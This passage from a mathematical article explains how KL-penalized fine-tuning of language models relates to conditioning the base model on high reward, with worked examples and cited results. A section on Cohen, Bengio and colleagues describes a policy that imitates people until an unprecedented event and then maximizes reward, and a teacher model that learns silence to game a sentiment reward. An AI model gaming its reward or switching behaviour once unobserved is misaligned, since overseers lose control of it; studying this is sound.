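The limit also relies on c staying fixed. Biret, Broniatowski and Cao (2016), in *A Gibbs Conditional theorem under extreme deviation*, let the threshold rise to infinity with n, for unbounded variables with very light tails. If it rises slowly, the tilted distribution whose mean is the current threshold is still a good approximation, and a fixed number of draws still become independent. If it rises quickly, they find that the approximation needs another term and independence can fail. If it rises even faster, every draw in the batch ends up close to the threshold.

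### Fixed total energy and fixed temperature

Physicists were already using the same pair of distributions in the nineteenth century. An isolated gas has a fixed total energy, and physicists describe it with the *microcanonical ensemble*, the distribution conditioned on that total. A system that exchanges energy with a much larger reservoir has a fixed temperature, but its energy fluctuates. Its distribution is the *canonical ensemble*, the physical counterpart of the tilted policy.

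A kept batch with an average of exactly c corresponds to the sealed gas. From the point of view of a single answer, the other n − 1 answers are the reservoir. This gives a second derivation of the tilt. For the batch to have total reward nc when its first answer is y, the others must supply nc − r(y), so

P(first answer is y | total is nc) ∝ p(y) · P(the other n − 1 rewards total nc − r(y)).

The others then need an average of c + [c − r(y)]/(n − 1), which is close to c. By Cramér's theorem, the probability that they reach it has exponent −(n − 1) times the rate function at this average. To first order, this is −(n − 1)I(c) − I′(c)[c − r(y)]. Only I′(c)r(y) depends on y, so the second factor is proportional to exp(I′(c)r(y)). The slope I′(c) is the tilt strength λ, so the result is the tilted policy again.

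Each unit of reward in one answer makes the remaining answers e^λ times as likely to bring the batch to the required total. In the example, the base model produces answers with reward 2 one-fourteenth as often as answers with reward 0. But when the average must be exactly 1, the remaining answers are 14 times as likely to bring the batch to the required total after a first answer with reward 2 as after one with reward 0. The two effects cancel, so the best and worst answers become equally common.

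Cheng, Qian and Zhu (2019) make this reservoir argument rigorous in *Asymptotic Behavior of a Sequence of Conditional Probability Distributions*. Their theorems do not require the reservoir to consist of copies of the small system, and they also cover strong interaction between the two, which adds a term to the exponent. They note that J. Willard Gibbs, who developed the picture of a system in a heat bath, did not derive the exponential in his 1902 book but called it the simplest case conceivable. They consider the principle named after Gibbs closer to Boltzmann's counting.

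The two ensembles give the same distribution for a single answer but different distributions for the total. The average reward of 100 independent draws from the tilted policy varies around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.077, while the average of a batch conditioned to have an average of exactly 1 does not vary. A policy with a KL penalty corresponds to the canonical ensemble, because the penalty β sets the temperature, the policy samples each answer independently, and later answers don't compensate for a run of bad ones. The conditioning account therefore describes such a policy's individual answers, or small groups of them, better than the fluctuations of a large batch.

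### From identical to non-identical draws

Probabilists turned Boltzmann's reasoning into limit theorems about a century later. Oldřich Vasicek proved convergence for one draw under particular kinds of events. In 1981, Jan van Campenhout and Thomas Cover treated one draw with the average fixed exactly. Their theorem gave a reason to use the maximum-entropy method, which recommends the distribution closest to a prior among those that match some known averages. They showed that if the averages come from many independent draws, the recommended distribution is, in the limit, the true conditional distribution of each draw. Csiszár's 1984 paper covered general convex sets and several draws at once, under the name conditional quasi-independence. Amir Dembo and Ofer Zeitouni later called the result the Gibbs conditioning principle, according to *Gibbs conditioning principle for log-concave independent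 random variables* (Cator and Ferrari, 2026).

Cator and Ferrari let each draw have its own distribution on the values 0, 1, 2 and so on, provided it is log-concave, meaning that the square of each probability is at least the product of its two neighbors. The three-answer example satisfies this, as does any pass/fail reward. They tilt every draw with the same λ, set the threshold to the expected total of the tilted draws, and condition the original draws on their total exceeding it. In the limit of many draws, any fixed number of them become independent, each with its own distribution tilted by λ. For pass/fail rewards, the tilt multiplies every draw's odds of success by e^λ, which matters when a batch mixes easy and hard prompts.

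Cator and Ferrari's proof relies on the fact that, under log-concavity, raising either the tilt or the required total shifts the conditioned draws upward. They use this to bound the distribution they want between two tilted ones, with tilts slightly below and slightly above λ, and then let both tilts approach λ. The proof does not use KL divergence.

The theorem also requires, roughly, that the variance of the total grow without limit, so that no single draw accounts for a lasting share of it. Cator and Ferrari show that the theorem can fail otherwise, using Gaussian variables whose variances have a finite sum. Conditioning on the total reduces the variance of the first variable, and this reduction does not vanish as n grows. Tilting a Gaussian does not change its variance, so the tilted distribution cannot be the limit.

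A version of the principle can also hold for draws that are dependent before conditioning. *Sharp Large Deviations and Gibbs Conditioning for Threshold Models* (2025) considers a portfolio of loans whose defaults are dependent because the loans are exposed to a common factor. Under the paper's conditions, given a high total loss, any fixed number of the loans behave in the limit like independent draws from one distribution.

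## The KL-versus-reward curve as a rate function

Yang and colleagues note that researchers commonly compare training methods by plotting a policy's expected reward against its KL divergence from the base model. The *KL-reward curve* gives the smallest divergence that a policy with expected reward c can have, so no method can do better than this curve. That smallest divergence is I(c), the rate function in Cramér's theorem. In the three-answer example, a policy with an expected reward of 1 must have a KL divergence of at least 0.471 nats from the base model, and the probability that n base-model answers average at least 1 falls as exp(−0.471n).

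### The smallest divergence for a given reward

The Pythagorean inequality has already shown that, among policies with expected reward c, the tilted policy is the closest to the base model, at a distance of I(c). The equation behind it holds for any policy q and any tilt strength λ for which Λ(λ) is finite:

KL(q||p) = λE_q[r] − Λ(λ) + KL(q||q_λ).

The last term is never negative. A policy with expected reward c therefore satisfies KL(q||p) ≥ λc − Λ(λ). The left side does not depend on λ, so we can use the λ that makes the right side largest:

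KL(q||p) ≥ I(c).

This is *Kullback's inequality*, and its two sides are equal only when q is the tilted policy with mean reward c.

Every λ gives a valid lower bound on the divergence, so we don't need to find the best one. In the example, setting λ = 1 gives a lower bound of 0.441 nats on the divergence from the base model for any policy with an expected reward of 1. The true minimum is 0.471 nats.

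One can also prove the theorem without computing anything, as TUM's *Cramér from Sanov* does for bounded rewards. The probability of an average near c falls at a rate equal to the smallest KL divergence among distributions with mean c, by Sanov's theorem, and at the rate I(c), by Cramér's theorem, so the two rates are equal. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information projection and Large deviation* instead first proves that the rate is a smallest KL divergence, then evaluates it by tilting.

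### Slope, curvature and endpoint

Write λ(c) for the tilt strength at which the mean reward is c, so that I(c) = λ(c)c − Λ(λ(c)). Differentiating gives

I′(c) = λ(c) + λ′(c)[c − Λ′(λ(c))].

The bracket is zero because Λ′(λ) is the mean reward c, so the slope of the curve at c is the tilt strength λ = 1/β.

Λ′ maps a tilt strength λ to a mean reward c, and I′ maps c back to λ. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Hypothesis testing asymptotics I* points out that these functions are inverses. Their derivatives are therefore reciprocals, so I″(c) = 1/Λ″(λ). Since Λ″(λ) is the variance of the reward under q_λ, the curvature of I at c is one over that variance.

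Here is the curve for the three-answer example. The last column is an approximation derived further below.

| KL penalty β | Expected reward c | KL divergence I(c), nats | Reward variance under q_λ | c by the square-root law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (base model) | 0.350 | 0 | 0.328 | 0.350 |
| 2 | 0.548 | 0.052 | 0.465 | 0.535 |
| 1 | 0.811 | 0.252 | 0.576 | 0.756 |
| 0.758 | 1.000 | 0.471 | 0.600 | 0.906 |
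| 0.5 | 1.385 | 1.106 | 0.502 | 1.201 |
| 0.333 | 1.752 | 2.002 | 0.241 | 1.495 |
| 0.2 | 1.966 | 2.793 | 0.034 | 1.703 |
| Approaching 0 | 2 | 2.996 | 0 | 1.751 |

At the base mean, λ is zero, so the curve is flat and the first gains in reward require very little KL divergence. Raising the expected reward from 0.35 to 0.384 takes about 0.0017 nats. Raising it by the same amount at the other end, from 1.966 to 2, takes 0.20 nats, more than a hundred times as much.

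Plots of trained policies often swap the axes, with KL divergence horizontal and reward vertical. The slope is then β, the extra reward per additional nat of KL. It is infinite at zero KL and falls steadily as KL grows.

For a bounded reward, the curve ends at the highest reward, which a policy achieves on average only if it always gives a top-scoring answer. If the base model gives such answers with total probability a, the closest such policy is the base model conditioned on giving one. Its KL divergence from the base model is −log a, however long the answers are. In the example, this is −log 0.05, or about 3.00 nats. For a pass/fail reward, it is 2.3 nats if the base model succeeds in 10% of its attempts and 6.9 nats if it succeeds in 0.1%.

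If the base model can get arbitrarily close to the highest reward but has probability zero of reaching it, as with a continuous score, the curve rises to infinity as the average reward approaches that maximum.

### A penalty and a budget

Training with a penalty maximizes E_q[r] − β KL(q||p). Among policies with the same expected reward c, the one with the smallest divergence does best, so the problem reduces to choosing the c that maximizes c − βI(c). Setting the derivative to zero gives I′(c) = 1/β, which is the slope condition again. Substituting I(c) = λc − Λ(λ) with λ = 1/β gives the value at the optimum:

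c − βI(c) = βΛ(1/β).

We already found this value from the normalizer Z. Dividing it by β shows that Λ(λ) is the maximum of λc − I(c) over c, so a second Legendre transform turns the rate function back into the cumulant generating function.

On a plot with reward on the vertical axis, all points with the same value of the objective lie on a straight line of slope β. Training with this penalty means searching for the highest such line that still touches the curve. That line meets the vertical axis at βΛ(1/β). In the example with β = 0.758, it touches the curve at 0.471 nats and a reward of 1, and meets the axis at 1 − 0.758 × 0.471 ≈ 0.643, the best value of J in the policy table near the start.

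With a KL budget Δ instead of a penalty, the best policy has the average reward c at which I(c) = Δ. The matching penalty is β = 1/I′(c). For a bounded reward, budgets strictly between zero and the endpoint match penalties one to one, because the curve has no straight stretches on which one β would fit several points. This correspondence fails for budgets beyond the endpoint. In the example, no policy can use a full 4 nats to raise its reward, no tilt strength gives a divergence of 4 nats, and if several texts share the top score, many different mixtures of them are optimal.

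With many prompts, the two descriptions match only if the budget limits the average divergence over prompts. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, uses such a budget, and its solution has one tilt strength for all prompts. This divides the budget optimally, because one more nat would add the same reward on every prompt. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) instead limits the divergence on each prompt separately, so the tilt strength has to vary from prompt to prompt.

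An average KL budget can give a noticeably higher success rate than the same limit applied to each problem separately. Suppose the base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 90% of the time. An average budget of 0.289 nats allows a tilt of log 9 on both, which raises the success rates to 50% and 98.8%, an average of 74.4%. With a separate limit of 0.289 nats on each problem, the easy one reaches 100% using 0.105 nats, the hard one reaches 38.7%, and the average is 69.4%.

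### The square-root law

Near the base mean μ, the curve is flat with curvature 1/σ², where σ² is the variance of the reward under the base model. So I(c) ≈ (c − μ)²/(2σ²), and solving for the gain in reward gives

c − μ ≈ σ√(2 KL).

Near the base model, doubling the gain in average reward takes about four times the KL divergence. If the reward is Gaussian under the base model, the rate function is exactly quadratic, so this scaling holds at any distance from the base model.

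For other rewards, the first correction comes from skewness. Expanding I(c) one order further adds κ/(3σ²) · KL to the gain, where κ is the third central moment of the reward, the mean of (r − μ)³ under the base model. The three-answer reward is skewed to the right, with κ ≈ 0.263, so its gain is larger than the law predicts. At β = 2 the law predicts a gain of 0.185, the corrected formula predicts 0.199, and the true gain is 0.198. At β = 0.5 the law predicts 0.85 and the true gain is 1.03. For the problem that the base model solves 90% of the time, the reward is skewed to the left and the law overestimates the gain. At the endpoint it predicts 0.138, but the largest possible gain is 0.1.

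Researchers saw the law in training runs before anyone had tied it to the tails of the reward. Bai and colleagues reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) that the score from their learned reward model rose roughly in a straight line against √KL. They explained this by expanding the reward and the KL divergence for a small change in the policy. In outline, the new policy is q = p(1 + δ), where δ depends on the answer and averages to zero under p. The gain in average reward is E_p[δr], which is proportional to the size of δ. The KL divergence is about ½E_p[δ²], which is proportional to the square of that size. So the gain is proportional to √KL.

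The same expansion shows that a straight line proves little about the quality of training. The gain is approximately ρσ√(2 KL), where ρ is the correlation between δ and the reward under the base model. Only the tilted policy has ρ = 1 to this order, since its δ is approximately λ(r − μ). A training run that keeps moving in a worse direction, such as one with ρ = 0.5, also produces a straight line, with half the tilted policy's slope.

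A Gaussian reward gives a straight line at any distance, so Bai and colleagues were not justified in inferring from the straight line that most of their training stayed in the regime of small changes. But their suggestion that the line might be an upper bound on the reward was a good guess.

### When the square root is an upper bound

Mroueh proved such a bound for *sub-Gaussian* rewards, meaning those whose cumulant generating function is no larger than that of some Gaussian with the same mean:

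Λ(λ) ≤ λμ + λ²s²/2 for all λ.

Mroueh and Nitsure state the same condition in a later version of the paper. The proof is short. Put the condition into KL(q||p) ≥ λc − Λ(λ), which gives KL(q||p) ≥ λ(c − μ) − λ²s²/2. The right side is largest at λ = (c − μ)/s², so KL(q||p) ≥ (c − μ)²/(2s²), or

c − μ ≤ s√(2 KL).

Here s must be at least the standard deviation σ, because the condition has to hold near λ = 0, and for a non-Gaussian reward s is often larger than σ. In the three-answer example σ is 0.572, while the smallest s that works is about 0.702. The curve starts out along σ√(2 KL), rises above it, and touches the bound s√(2 KL) once, at a divergence of about 1.72 nats. Using the measured standard deviation in the bound would wrongly rule out most of this curve.

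A bounded reward is always sub-Gaussian, with s at most half the distance between its lowest and highest values. For a pass/fail reward, this means the gain in success rate is at most √(KL/2). Raising the success rate by 40 percentage points therefore takes at least 0.32 nats of KL, whatever the base model's success rate. Raising it from 10% to 50% takes at least 0.511 nats. Mroueh points out that typical learned reward models are unbounded because their last layer can output any number, so a limit on their gain requires an assumption about the reward's tails.

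For rewards with somewhat heavier tails, called *sub-gamma*, Mroueh's bound has an extra term proportional to KL. For example, the bound for an exponential reward with mean 1 is √(2 KL) + KL. At 5 nats, the bound is 8.2 and the tilted policy gains 7.1, while the square-root law with σ = 1 would give only 3.2. The slope β stays above 1 here, so each additional nat adds more than one unit of reward.

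All these bounds apply to every policy q, because the proof doesn't depend on how q was trained. Mroueh concludes that a better algorithm cannot exceed them, and that raising them requires a base model whose reward has a heavier tail.

### The gain as a sum of two divergences

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give an exact formula for the gain of the optimal policy:

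E_{q_λ}[r] − E_p[r] = β [KL(q_λ||p) + KL(p||q_λ)].

The sum in brackets is the *Jeffreys divergence*. The proof starts by writing the reward as r = β log (q_λ/p) + βΛ(λ). Its average under q_λ is β KL(q_λ||p) + βΛ(λ), and its average under p is −β KL(p||q_λ) + βΛ(λ). Subtracting the second average from the first cancels the Λ term and gives the formula. The only assumption about tails is that the tilted policy exists and has a finite mean reward, but the formula holds only for the exact optimum.

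A similar identity appeared earlier in learning theory. *Information-theoretic Characterizations of Generalization Error for the Gibbs Algorithm* (2022) studies an algorithm that samples a model's parameters with probability proportional to a prior times exp(−γ × training loss). Its expected loss on new data exceeds its expected training loss by exactly 1/γ times a symmetrized KL divergence. This divergence is between the joint distribution of the parameters and training data and the product of their marginal distributions.

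When the reward is Gaussian with variance σ², the square-root law gives the same gain at every β as the formula that Monteiro Paes and colleagues say disproves it. Tilting by λ = 1/β shifts the mean reward by λσ² and leaves the variance unchanged, so the KL divergence is λ²σ²/2 in each direction. Their formula multiplies the sum of the two divergences by β, which gives β · λ²σ² = λσ². The square-root law gives σ√(λ²σ²), which is also λσ².

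The two formulas look different because the new one contains β, which changes along the curve. For a Gaussian reward, β = σ/√(2 KL) and the Jeffreys divergence is 2 KL, so their product is σ√(2 KL). The new formula and the three-answer example both rule out a square-root law that is exact for every reward distribution, but Mroueh claimed only an upper bound under a tail condition. For a Gaussian reward, the tilted policy achieves that bound at every KL budget, although Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe it as one that no policy can achieve.

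Plotting the tilt strength λ against the mean reward shows how the two results are related. The curve starts from zero at the base mean μ. At mean reward c, the rectangle with sides λ and c − μ has area λ(c − μ), which by the formula is the Jeffreys divergence. The curve divides this rectangle into two parts. The area below it is the integral of the slope I′, which is I(c), or KL(q_λ||p). The area above it is Λ(λ) − λμ, or KL(p||q_λ). For a Gaussian reward the curve is a straight line and the two areas are equal. In the example at c = 1 they are 0.471 and 0.386, and 0.758 times their sum is 0.65, the correct gain.

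Monteiro Paes and colleagues also write the gain as the covariance between r and exp(λr)/Z under the base model. This formula has no average under q_λ, so one can estimate the gain from the base model's answers before any training.

### Policies close to the curve

Training never reaches the curve exactly. It would matter little for the conditioning account if a policy with nearly the best reward also had nearly the right distribution over answers, and Yang and colleagues prove that it does. Suppose the budget is I(c), the policy q stays within it, and its expected reward is c − ε. The first equation of this section becomes

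KL(q||q_λ) = KL(q||p) − I(c) + λε.

Since KL(q||p) is at most I(c), the policy's KL divergence from the tilted policy is at most λε nats. It equals λε when KL(q||p) = I(c).

For example, a policy could give a reward-2 answer with probability 0.332 and otherwise answer like the base model. Its divergence from the base model is 0.471 nats, the same as that of the tilted policy with mean reward 1, but its expected reward is only 0.898. Multiplying the shortfall of 0.102 by λ = 1.32 gives its divergence from the tilted policy, 0.134 nats. Its answers have rewards 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.467, 0.167 and 0.366, compared with 0.300, 0.400 and 0.300 under the tilted policy. A policy with a moderate loss of reward can therefore have a clearly different mix of answers.

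The guarantee weakens as the penalty shrinks. A shortfall of 0.05 allows at most 0.066 nats at β = 0.758 but 0.25 nats at β = 0.2, because a policy close to the highest reward can change a lot without losing much reward.

One can also compare a policy q with the tilted policy that has the same expected reward, rather than the same divergence from the base model p. Dymetman proves that this tilted policy minimizes KL(q||q_λ) over all tilted policies q_λ. The minimum is KL(q||p) minus the value of the curve at q's expected reward. For the mixture, it is 0.471 − 0.346, or about 0.126 nats, so the tilted policy achieves the same expected reward with over a quarter less divergence from the base model.

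## Which draws are averaged: answers, prompts and shared hidden causes

The Gibbs conditioning principle requires a batch of independent draws, but the training objective contains only a policy, a reward and a penalty. To read the tilted policy as a conditioned base model, we have to decide what the draws are. They could be many answers to one prompt, or one answer to each of many prompts. Both choices lead to the tilted policy if the draws are independent, but may not if the whole batch shares a hidden cause.

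### Many answers to one prompt

The principle applies exactly here. Once the model's weights and the prompt are fixed, separately sampled answers share no other cause, so they are independent and have the same distribution. The tone or method the model uses in one answer doesn't affect the next.

The batch is hypothetical, since a deployed model usually gives one answer to a prompt. Some training algorithms, such as GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), sample a group of answers to each prompt, but GRPO compares the answers within a group and does not discard groups with a low average. So q_λ is the distribution that a single answer would have if it came from a large batch that happened to have an average reward of c.

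### One answer to each of many prompts

Real training uses many prompts, and its objective averages over them:

J = average over prompts x of { E_q[r | x] − β KL(q||p on x) }.

*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet et al., 2026) points out that this objective splits into a separate problem for each prompt. These problems all have the same β, so every prompt gets a tilted policy with the same λ = 1/β.

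Conditioning gives the same result. We fix a long list of prompts, draw one base-model answer to each, and keep the batch only if the average reward over the list is at least c. If we tilt every prompt by the same λ, the factor that converts a batch's tilted probability to its base-model probability is exp(−λS + ΣΛ_x(λ)), where S is the total reward and Λ_x is the cumulant generating function for prompt x. Only S varies from batch to batch, so batches with the same total have the same relative odds under both distributions, as they did with a single prompt. If λ differed between prompts, the factor would also depend on which prompts the reward came from. Cator and Ferrari's theorem for non-identical draws gives the limit for log-concave rewards, provided that no small group of prompts dominates the variance of the total.

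Suppose each prompt's rewards are Gaussian under the base model, with variance 1 for half of the prompts and variance 4 for the other half. The gain λσ² and the KL divergence λ²σ²/2 are proportional to the variance, so both are four times as large for the high-variance prompts. With λ = 0.5, the gains are 0.5 and 2, and the divergences are 0.125 and 0.5 nats.

The average gain is 1.25 and the average divergence is 0.3125 nats. The Gaussian rate function also gives 0.3125 for a gain of 1.25, since the average variance per draw is 2.5 and 1.25²/(2 × 2.5) = 0.3125.

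The list of prompts has to stay fixed. If each draw included a random prompt as well as an answer, a high average would come partly from drawing easier prompts. Suppose the base model solves half of the prompts 10% of the time and the other half 90% of the time. Tilting prompts and answers together by log 9 weights each prompt by its normalizer Z, which is 1.8 for the hard prompts and 8.2 for the easy ones, so 82% of the prompts would be easy. A policy has no control over which prompts it receives, and the training objective does not change their distribution.

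### Prompts with different tilt strengths

Not every training method has a common λ. A separate KL budget for each prompt gives different tilt strengths, unlike a budget on the average divergence, which *ARES* (2025) proves equivalent to a single β. Dividing each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation also gives different tilt strengths. Here are all three rules for the two kinds of Gaussian prompt, with the same average divergence of 0.3125 nats:

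| Rule | λ for variance 1 and 4 | Gains | Average gain | Event to condition on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One penalty β | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 2 | 1.25 | Overall average gain of at least 1.25 |
| Equal KL budgets | 0.791, 0.395 | 0.791, 1.581 | 1.186 | Average gain of at least 0.791 on the first kind and 1.581 on the second |
| Rewards divided by σ | 0.791, 0.395 | 0.791, 1.581 | 1.186 | Average gain of at least 0.791 standard deviations |

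The three events are equally improbable to leading exponential order. The last two produce the same policies only because these rewards are Gaussian.

If we condition on a weighted average reward, with weight w_x on prompt x, that prompt's tilt strength becomes λw_x. The algebra is the same, with the weighted total in place of S. Dividing each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation σ_x sets w_x = 1/σ_x. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) distinguishes this from dividing all rewards by one global standard deviation, which only rescales β and so keeps the tilt strength the same across prompts.

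GRPO normalizes rewards within each prompt. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that in large groups this amounts to dividing the reward by its standard deviation under the current policy, so each prompt's weight changes during training. For a pass/fail reward the weight is 1/√(s(1 − s)), where s is the current success rate. The weight is 2 for a prompt the policy solves half the time and about 10 for one it solves 99% of the time.

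GRPO also departs from the tilted policy because, as Vojnovic and Yun find, its usual penalty acts like KL(p||q) instead of KL(q||p). A stationary policy of the training is then p(y) divided by 1 − A(y)/β, where A(y) is the normalized reward. This factor is not exponential in A(y), so conditioning on an average of A does not produce the policy. Using KL(q||p) and not dividing the reward by its standard deviation restores the ordinary tilted policy.

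Where the penalty enters also matters. Some implementations subtract it from the reward before normalizing, so the same number divides both and their ratio stays the same on every prompt. A policy flexible enough to fit each prompt separately therefore still has its optimum at the common λ. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) objects that the weight on the penalty then varies across prompts and over training, but the weight on the reward varies by the same factor.

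Matrenok and colleagues study a deliberate departure. They replace the success rate in the objective with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers succeeds. The optimum is still a tilted policy on each prompt, but β becomes

β_x = β / [k(1 − s)^(k−1)],

where s is the success rate on that prompt after training. Take β = 0.5 and two prompts that the base model solves 10% and 90% of the time. The ordinary objective raises these rates to 45.1% and 98.5%. With k = 4 they become 39.5% and 90.1%, because four attempts at the easy prompt almost always include a success already. The corresponding event is a high weighted average in which the easy prompt hardly counts. Its weights depend on the trained success rates, so one has to solve for the optimum before one can even state the event.

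### A manner shared by the whole batch

So far, the answers have been independent given their prompts. Now suppose the base model has two modes of answering, ordinary and good. Rewards are Gaussian with variance 1 in both modes, with mean 0 in the ordinary mode and mean 2 in the good one. The model uses the good mode with probability 0.1. It may sample the mode separately for each answer or once for the whole batch. The second case could arise if the answers are successive replies in one conversation, or if a randomly chosen instruction applies to all of them.

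A single answer has the same distribution in both cases, but batches with an average reward of at least 2 look very different:

| | Manner chosen for each answer | Manner chosen once per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, 10 answers | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.05 |
| Rate per answer, nats | 1.008 | 0 |
| Share of answers in the good manner, large n | 47.5% | 100% |
| Rise in mean reward within each manner, large n | 1.05 | 0 |

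If the manner is chosen separately for each answer, the draws are independent and Gibbs conditioning applies. The tilted policy with mean reward 2 (λ ≈ 1.05) puts more probability than the base model on the good manner and, within each manner, on high-reward answers.

If the manner persists across answers, a high average has a much more probable explanation. The whole batch is in the good manner with probability 0.1, however many answers it contains, and about half of such batches average at least 2. Nearly all kept batches are therefore ordinary samples of the good manner. The independence premise fails because the answers are independent only once we know the manner.

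Training on single answers leads to the left column whether or not the manner persists, because the objective depends on the base model only through the distribution of one answer. At β ≈ 0.953, its optimum is the tilted policy with 47.5% good answers. When the manner persists across a batch, conditioning the batch on a high average reward does not give this policy.

### Averages that no tilt makes typical

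Training could instead treat the batch as one unit, adding up rewards and KL divergence over all its answers. The optimal policy would then tilt the base model's distribution over whole batches. Even so, conditioning on a high average reward can give a different distribution from tilting.

With a persistent manner, the probability that the average is close to c is a sum of two terms, one for each manner, with exponents −nc²/2 and −n(c − 2)²/2. The larger term dominates for large n, so the rate function is

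I(c) = the smaller of c²/2 and (c − 2)²/2.

The function is zero at c = 0 and c = 2 and rises to 0.5 in between, so it is not convex. The probability of 0.1 no longer appears because it contributes a fixed term, −log 0.1 ≈ 2.3 nats, which goes to zero when divided by n as n grows.

*The large deviation approach to statistical mechanics* (2008) works through the same example with means −1 and 1 and equal probabilities, and credits it to Ioffe. A Legendre transform always produces a convex function, so here it returns the *convex envelope* of I rather than I itself. The envelope is the highest convex function that nowhere exceeds I, and it is zero between the two means.

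Suppose a batch has 100 answers and the target average is 1. Given a batch average of exactly 1, the manner is still ordinary with probability 0.9, because the mean rewards of the two manners are equally far from the target. Under either manner, the individual rewards are then approximately Gaussian with mean 1. The tilted distribution over batches with an expected average of 1 instead uses each manner about half the time, with λ ≈ 0.011. A typical batch from it averages close to 0 or close to 2, and an average near 1 almost never occurs, because the batch average has a standard deviation of only 0.1 within each manner.

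The KL-reward curve and the rate function also differ. The tilted distribution over batches reaches an expected average reward of 1 at a total divergence of about 0.5 nats, or 0.005 nats per answer, whereas the rate for averages close to 1 is 0.5 nats per answer. They differ because an expected reward constrains only the mean over batches, and a policy can meet it by mixing high-reward and low-reward batches.

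Touchette (2014), in *Equivalence and nonequivalence of ensembles*, shows that conditioning and tilting agree for large systems whenever the rate function is convex. The rate function is always convex for independent, identically distributed draws, and it is convex for some dependent draws too. Chetrite and Touchette (2014), in *Nonequilibrium Markov processes conditioned on large deviations*, assume a convex rate function when they extend the conditioning account to random processes in time.

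### Paying once to change manner

A KL penalty on the whole batch is surprisingly weak when the same manner persists across all the answers. Tilting 100 answers with λ = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the good manner by e²⁰, so the policy almost always adopts it. The mean reward is 2.1 and the total divergence is about 2.8 nats, of which 2.3 come from the change of manner. If the manner were chosen separately for each answer, the same mean reward would require more than 100 nats.

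*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves a result of this kind for a base policy that is a Bayesian mixture of many predictors. Some of these predictors imitate people until an unprecedented event and then maximize reward. The training data cannot rule them out, because they make the same predictions as ordinary imitators until the event. An agent can therefore switch to nearly optimal behavior after the event, and the resulting KL divergence from the base policy depends mainly on the length of the shortest program that describes the reward and the event. It does not grow in proportion to the number of actions that follow.

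In one experiment, the language model Mixtral-8x7B played both a teacher and a student in a 256-token conversation, and reinforcement learning trained the teacher to get replies with positive sentiment. An empty reply from the student earned 0.5 out of 1. With a KL budget of 20 nats for the conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student fell silent too. A large share of the divergence came from the first few replies, and staying silent after that added little.

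Cohen and colleagues then made the conversations longer without raising the KL budget. Empty replies became more frequent with a budget of 20 nats and stayed about as frequent with 10. If each empty reply had used up its own part of the budget, spreading the budget over more replies should have made empty ones rarer. This is good evidence that a manner of replying can persist within a conversation in a real base model, but it isn't evidence that separately sampled answers depend on each other.

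### The objection that the batch is fictitious

A skeptic can accept all the mathematics and still deny that it explains anything about training, because nobody draws the batch or observes its average. The developer chooses β, and we then work out the average reward c that would have led to the same policy.

A similar dispute surrounds the maximum-entropy method, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes promoted as a general rule of inference. The method sets an expected value equal to an observed average. In *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, Jos Uffink calls Jaynes's argument for equating the two unsatisfactory. *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* (2006) adds that the expected value can be very improbable if a distribution has two modes, as happened with the batches that average near 0 or 2. That paper accepts the method only as a shortcut for conditioning large samples, the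 case that van Campenhout and Cover had justified.

However, the tilted policy can be justified without the batch. It maximizes J for a single answer to a single prompt, and the proof in the first section uses neither independence nor a limit. The criticism of Jaynes is also weaker here. Jaynes had to justify turning an observed average into a constraint on an expectation, whereas the developer puts an expected reward in the training objective from the start.

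With this reply the formula still holds, but part of the objection remains. Conditioning cannot show that a developer should use a KL penalty, or which β to choose, because the event was chosen to match the objective. When the draws are independent, though, conditioning does give a prediction that can be tested without training anything. If one samples many batches from the base model and keeps those with a high average reward, the individual answers in them should follow q_λ.

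## Averaging along one long episode: tokens, actions and chance

If every token in a long answer earns a reward, the tokens can serve as the batch. The average reward is then a property of a single text, and we can condition the base model on that average being high without imagining a batch of answers that were never sampled. This argument requires that the reward be a sum over steps and that each step depend only weakly on steps long before it.

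### Independent tokens

Yang and colleagues treat the simplest case. The base model draws each of an answer's m tokens independently from the same distribution p, and the answer's reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the tilted policy for the whole answer splits into identical factors:

q_λ(y₁, …, yₘ) = Π p(yᵢ) exp(λr(yᵢ)) / E_p[exp(λr)].

The tokens remain independent, and each now follows the tilted token distribution. The KL divergence of the answer is m times that of a single token, so a budget of mδ nats for the answer allows δ nats per token.

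Their example has three tokens with base probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The rewards are the logarithms of a second distribution, (2/3, 1/9, 2/9). Adding log 9 to each reward doesn't change the tilt and gives rewards of 1.79, 0 and 0.69, with a base average of 0.705 per token. A budget of 0.11 nats per token corresponds to λ ≈ 0.71. The token probabilities become 0.389, 0.164 and 0.447, and the average reward rises to 1.007. The third token becomes less likely because its reward is slightly below the base average, even though it is higher than the second token's.

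Cramér's theorem here applies to the tokens of one answer. The probability that an m-token base-model answer averages at least 1.007 per token falls as exp(−0.11m), which is about 2 × 10⁻⁵ for 100 tokens, ignoring the prefactor. Yang and colleagues also prove a large-deviation principle for the tilted policy's own answers. The rate at an average of t is the KL divergence from the tilted distribution with mean t to q_λ. In the example, a long answer from the trained policy almost never averages as low as the base model's 0.705, because the probability of this decays as exp(−0.104m).

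The reward has to be the total over the tokens. If the reward function returned the average per token and β stayed the same for all answer lengths, the tilt on each token would be λ/m, and training would hardly change the tokens of a long answer.

### Tokens with memory

Real tokens depend on the text before them. In *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) let each token depend on a fixed number of preceding ones. The *state* is these preceding tokens together with the prompt, and the answer is a Markov chain, a random sequence of states in which each move depends only on the current state. The base model moves from state i to state j with probability P_ij, earning reward r_ij. They assume that the chain can eventually get from any state to any other and does not cycle with a fixed period.

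The *tilted matrix* has the entries

G_ij = P_ij exp(λr_ij).

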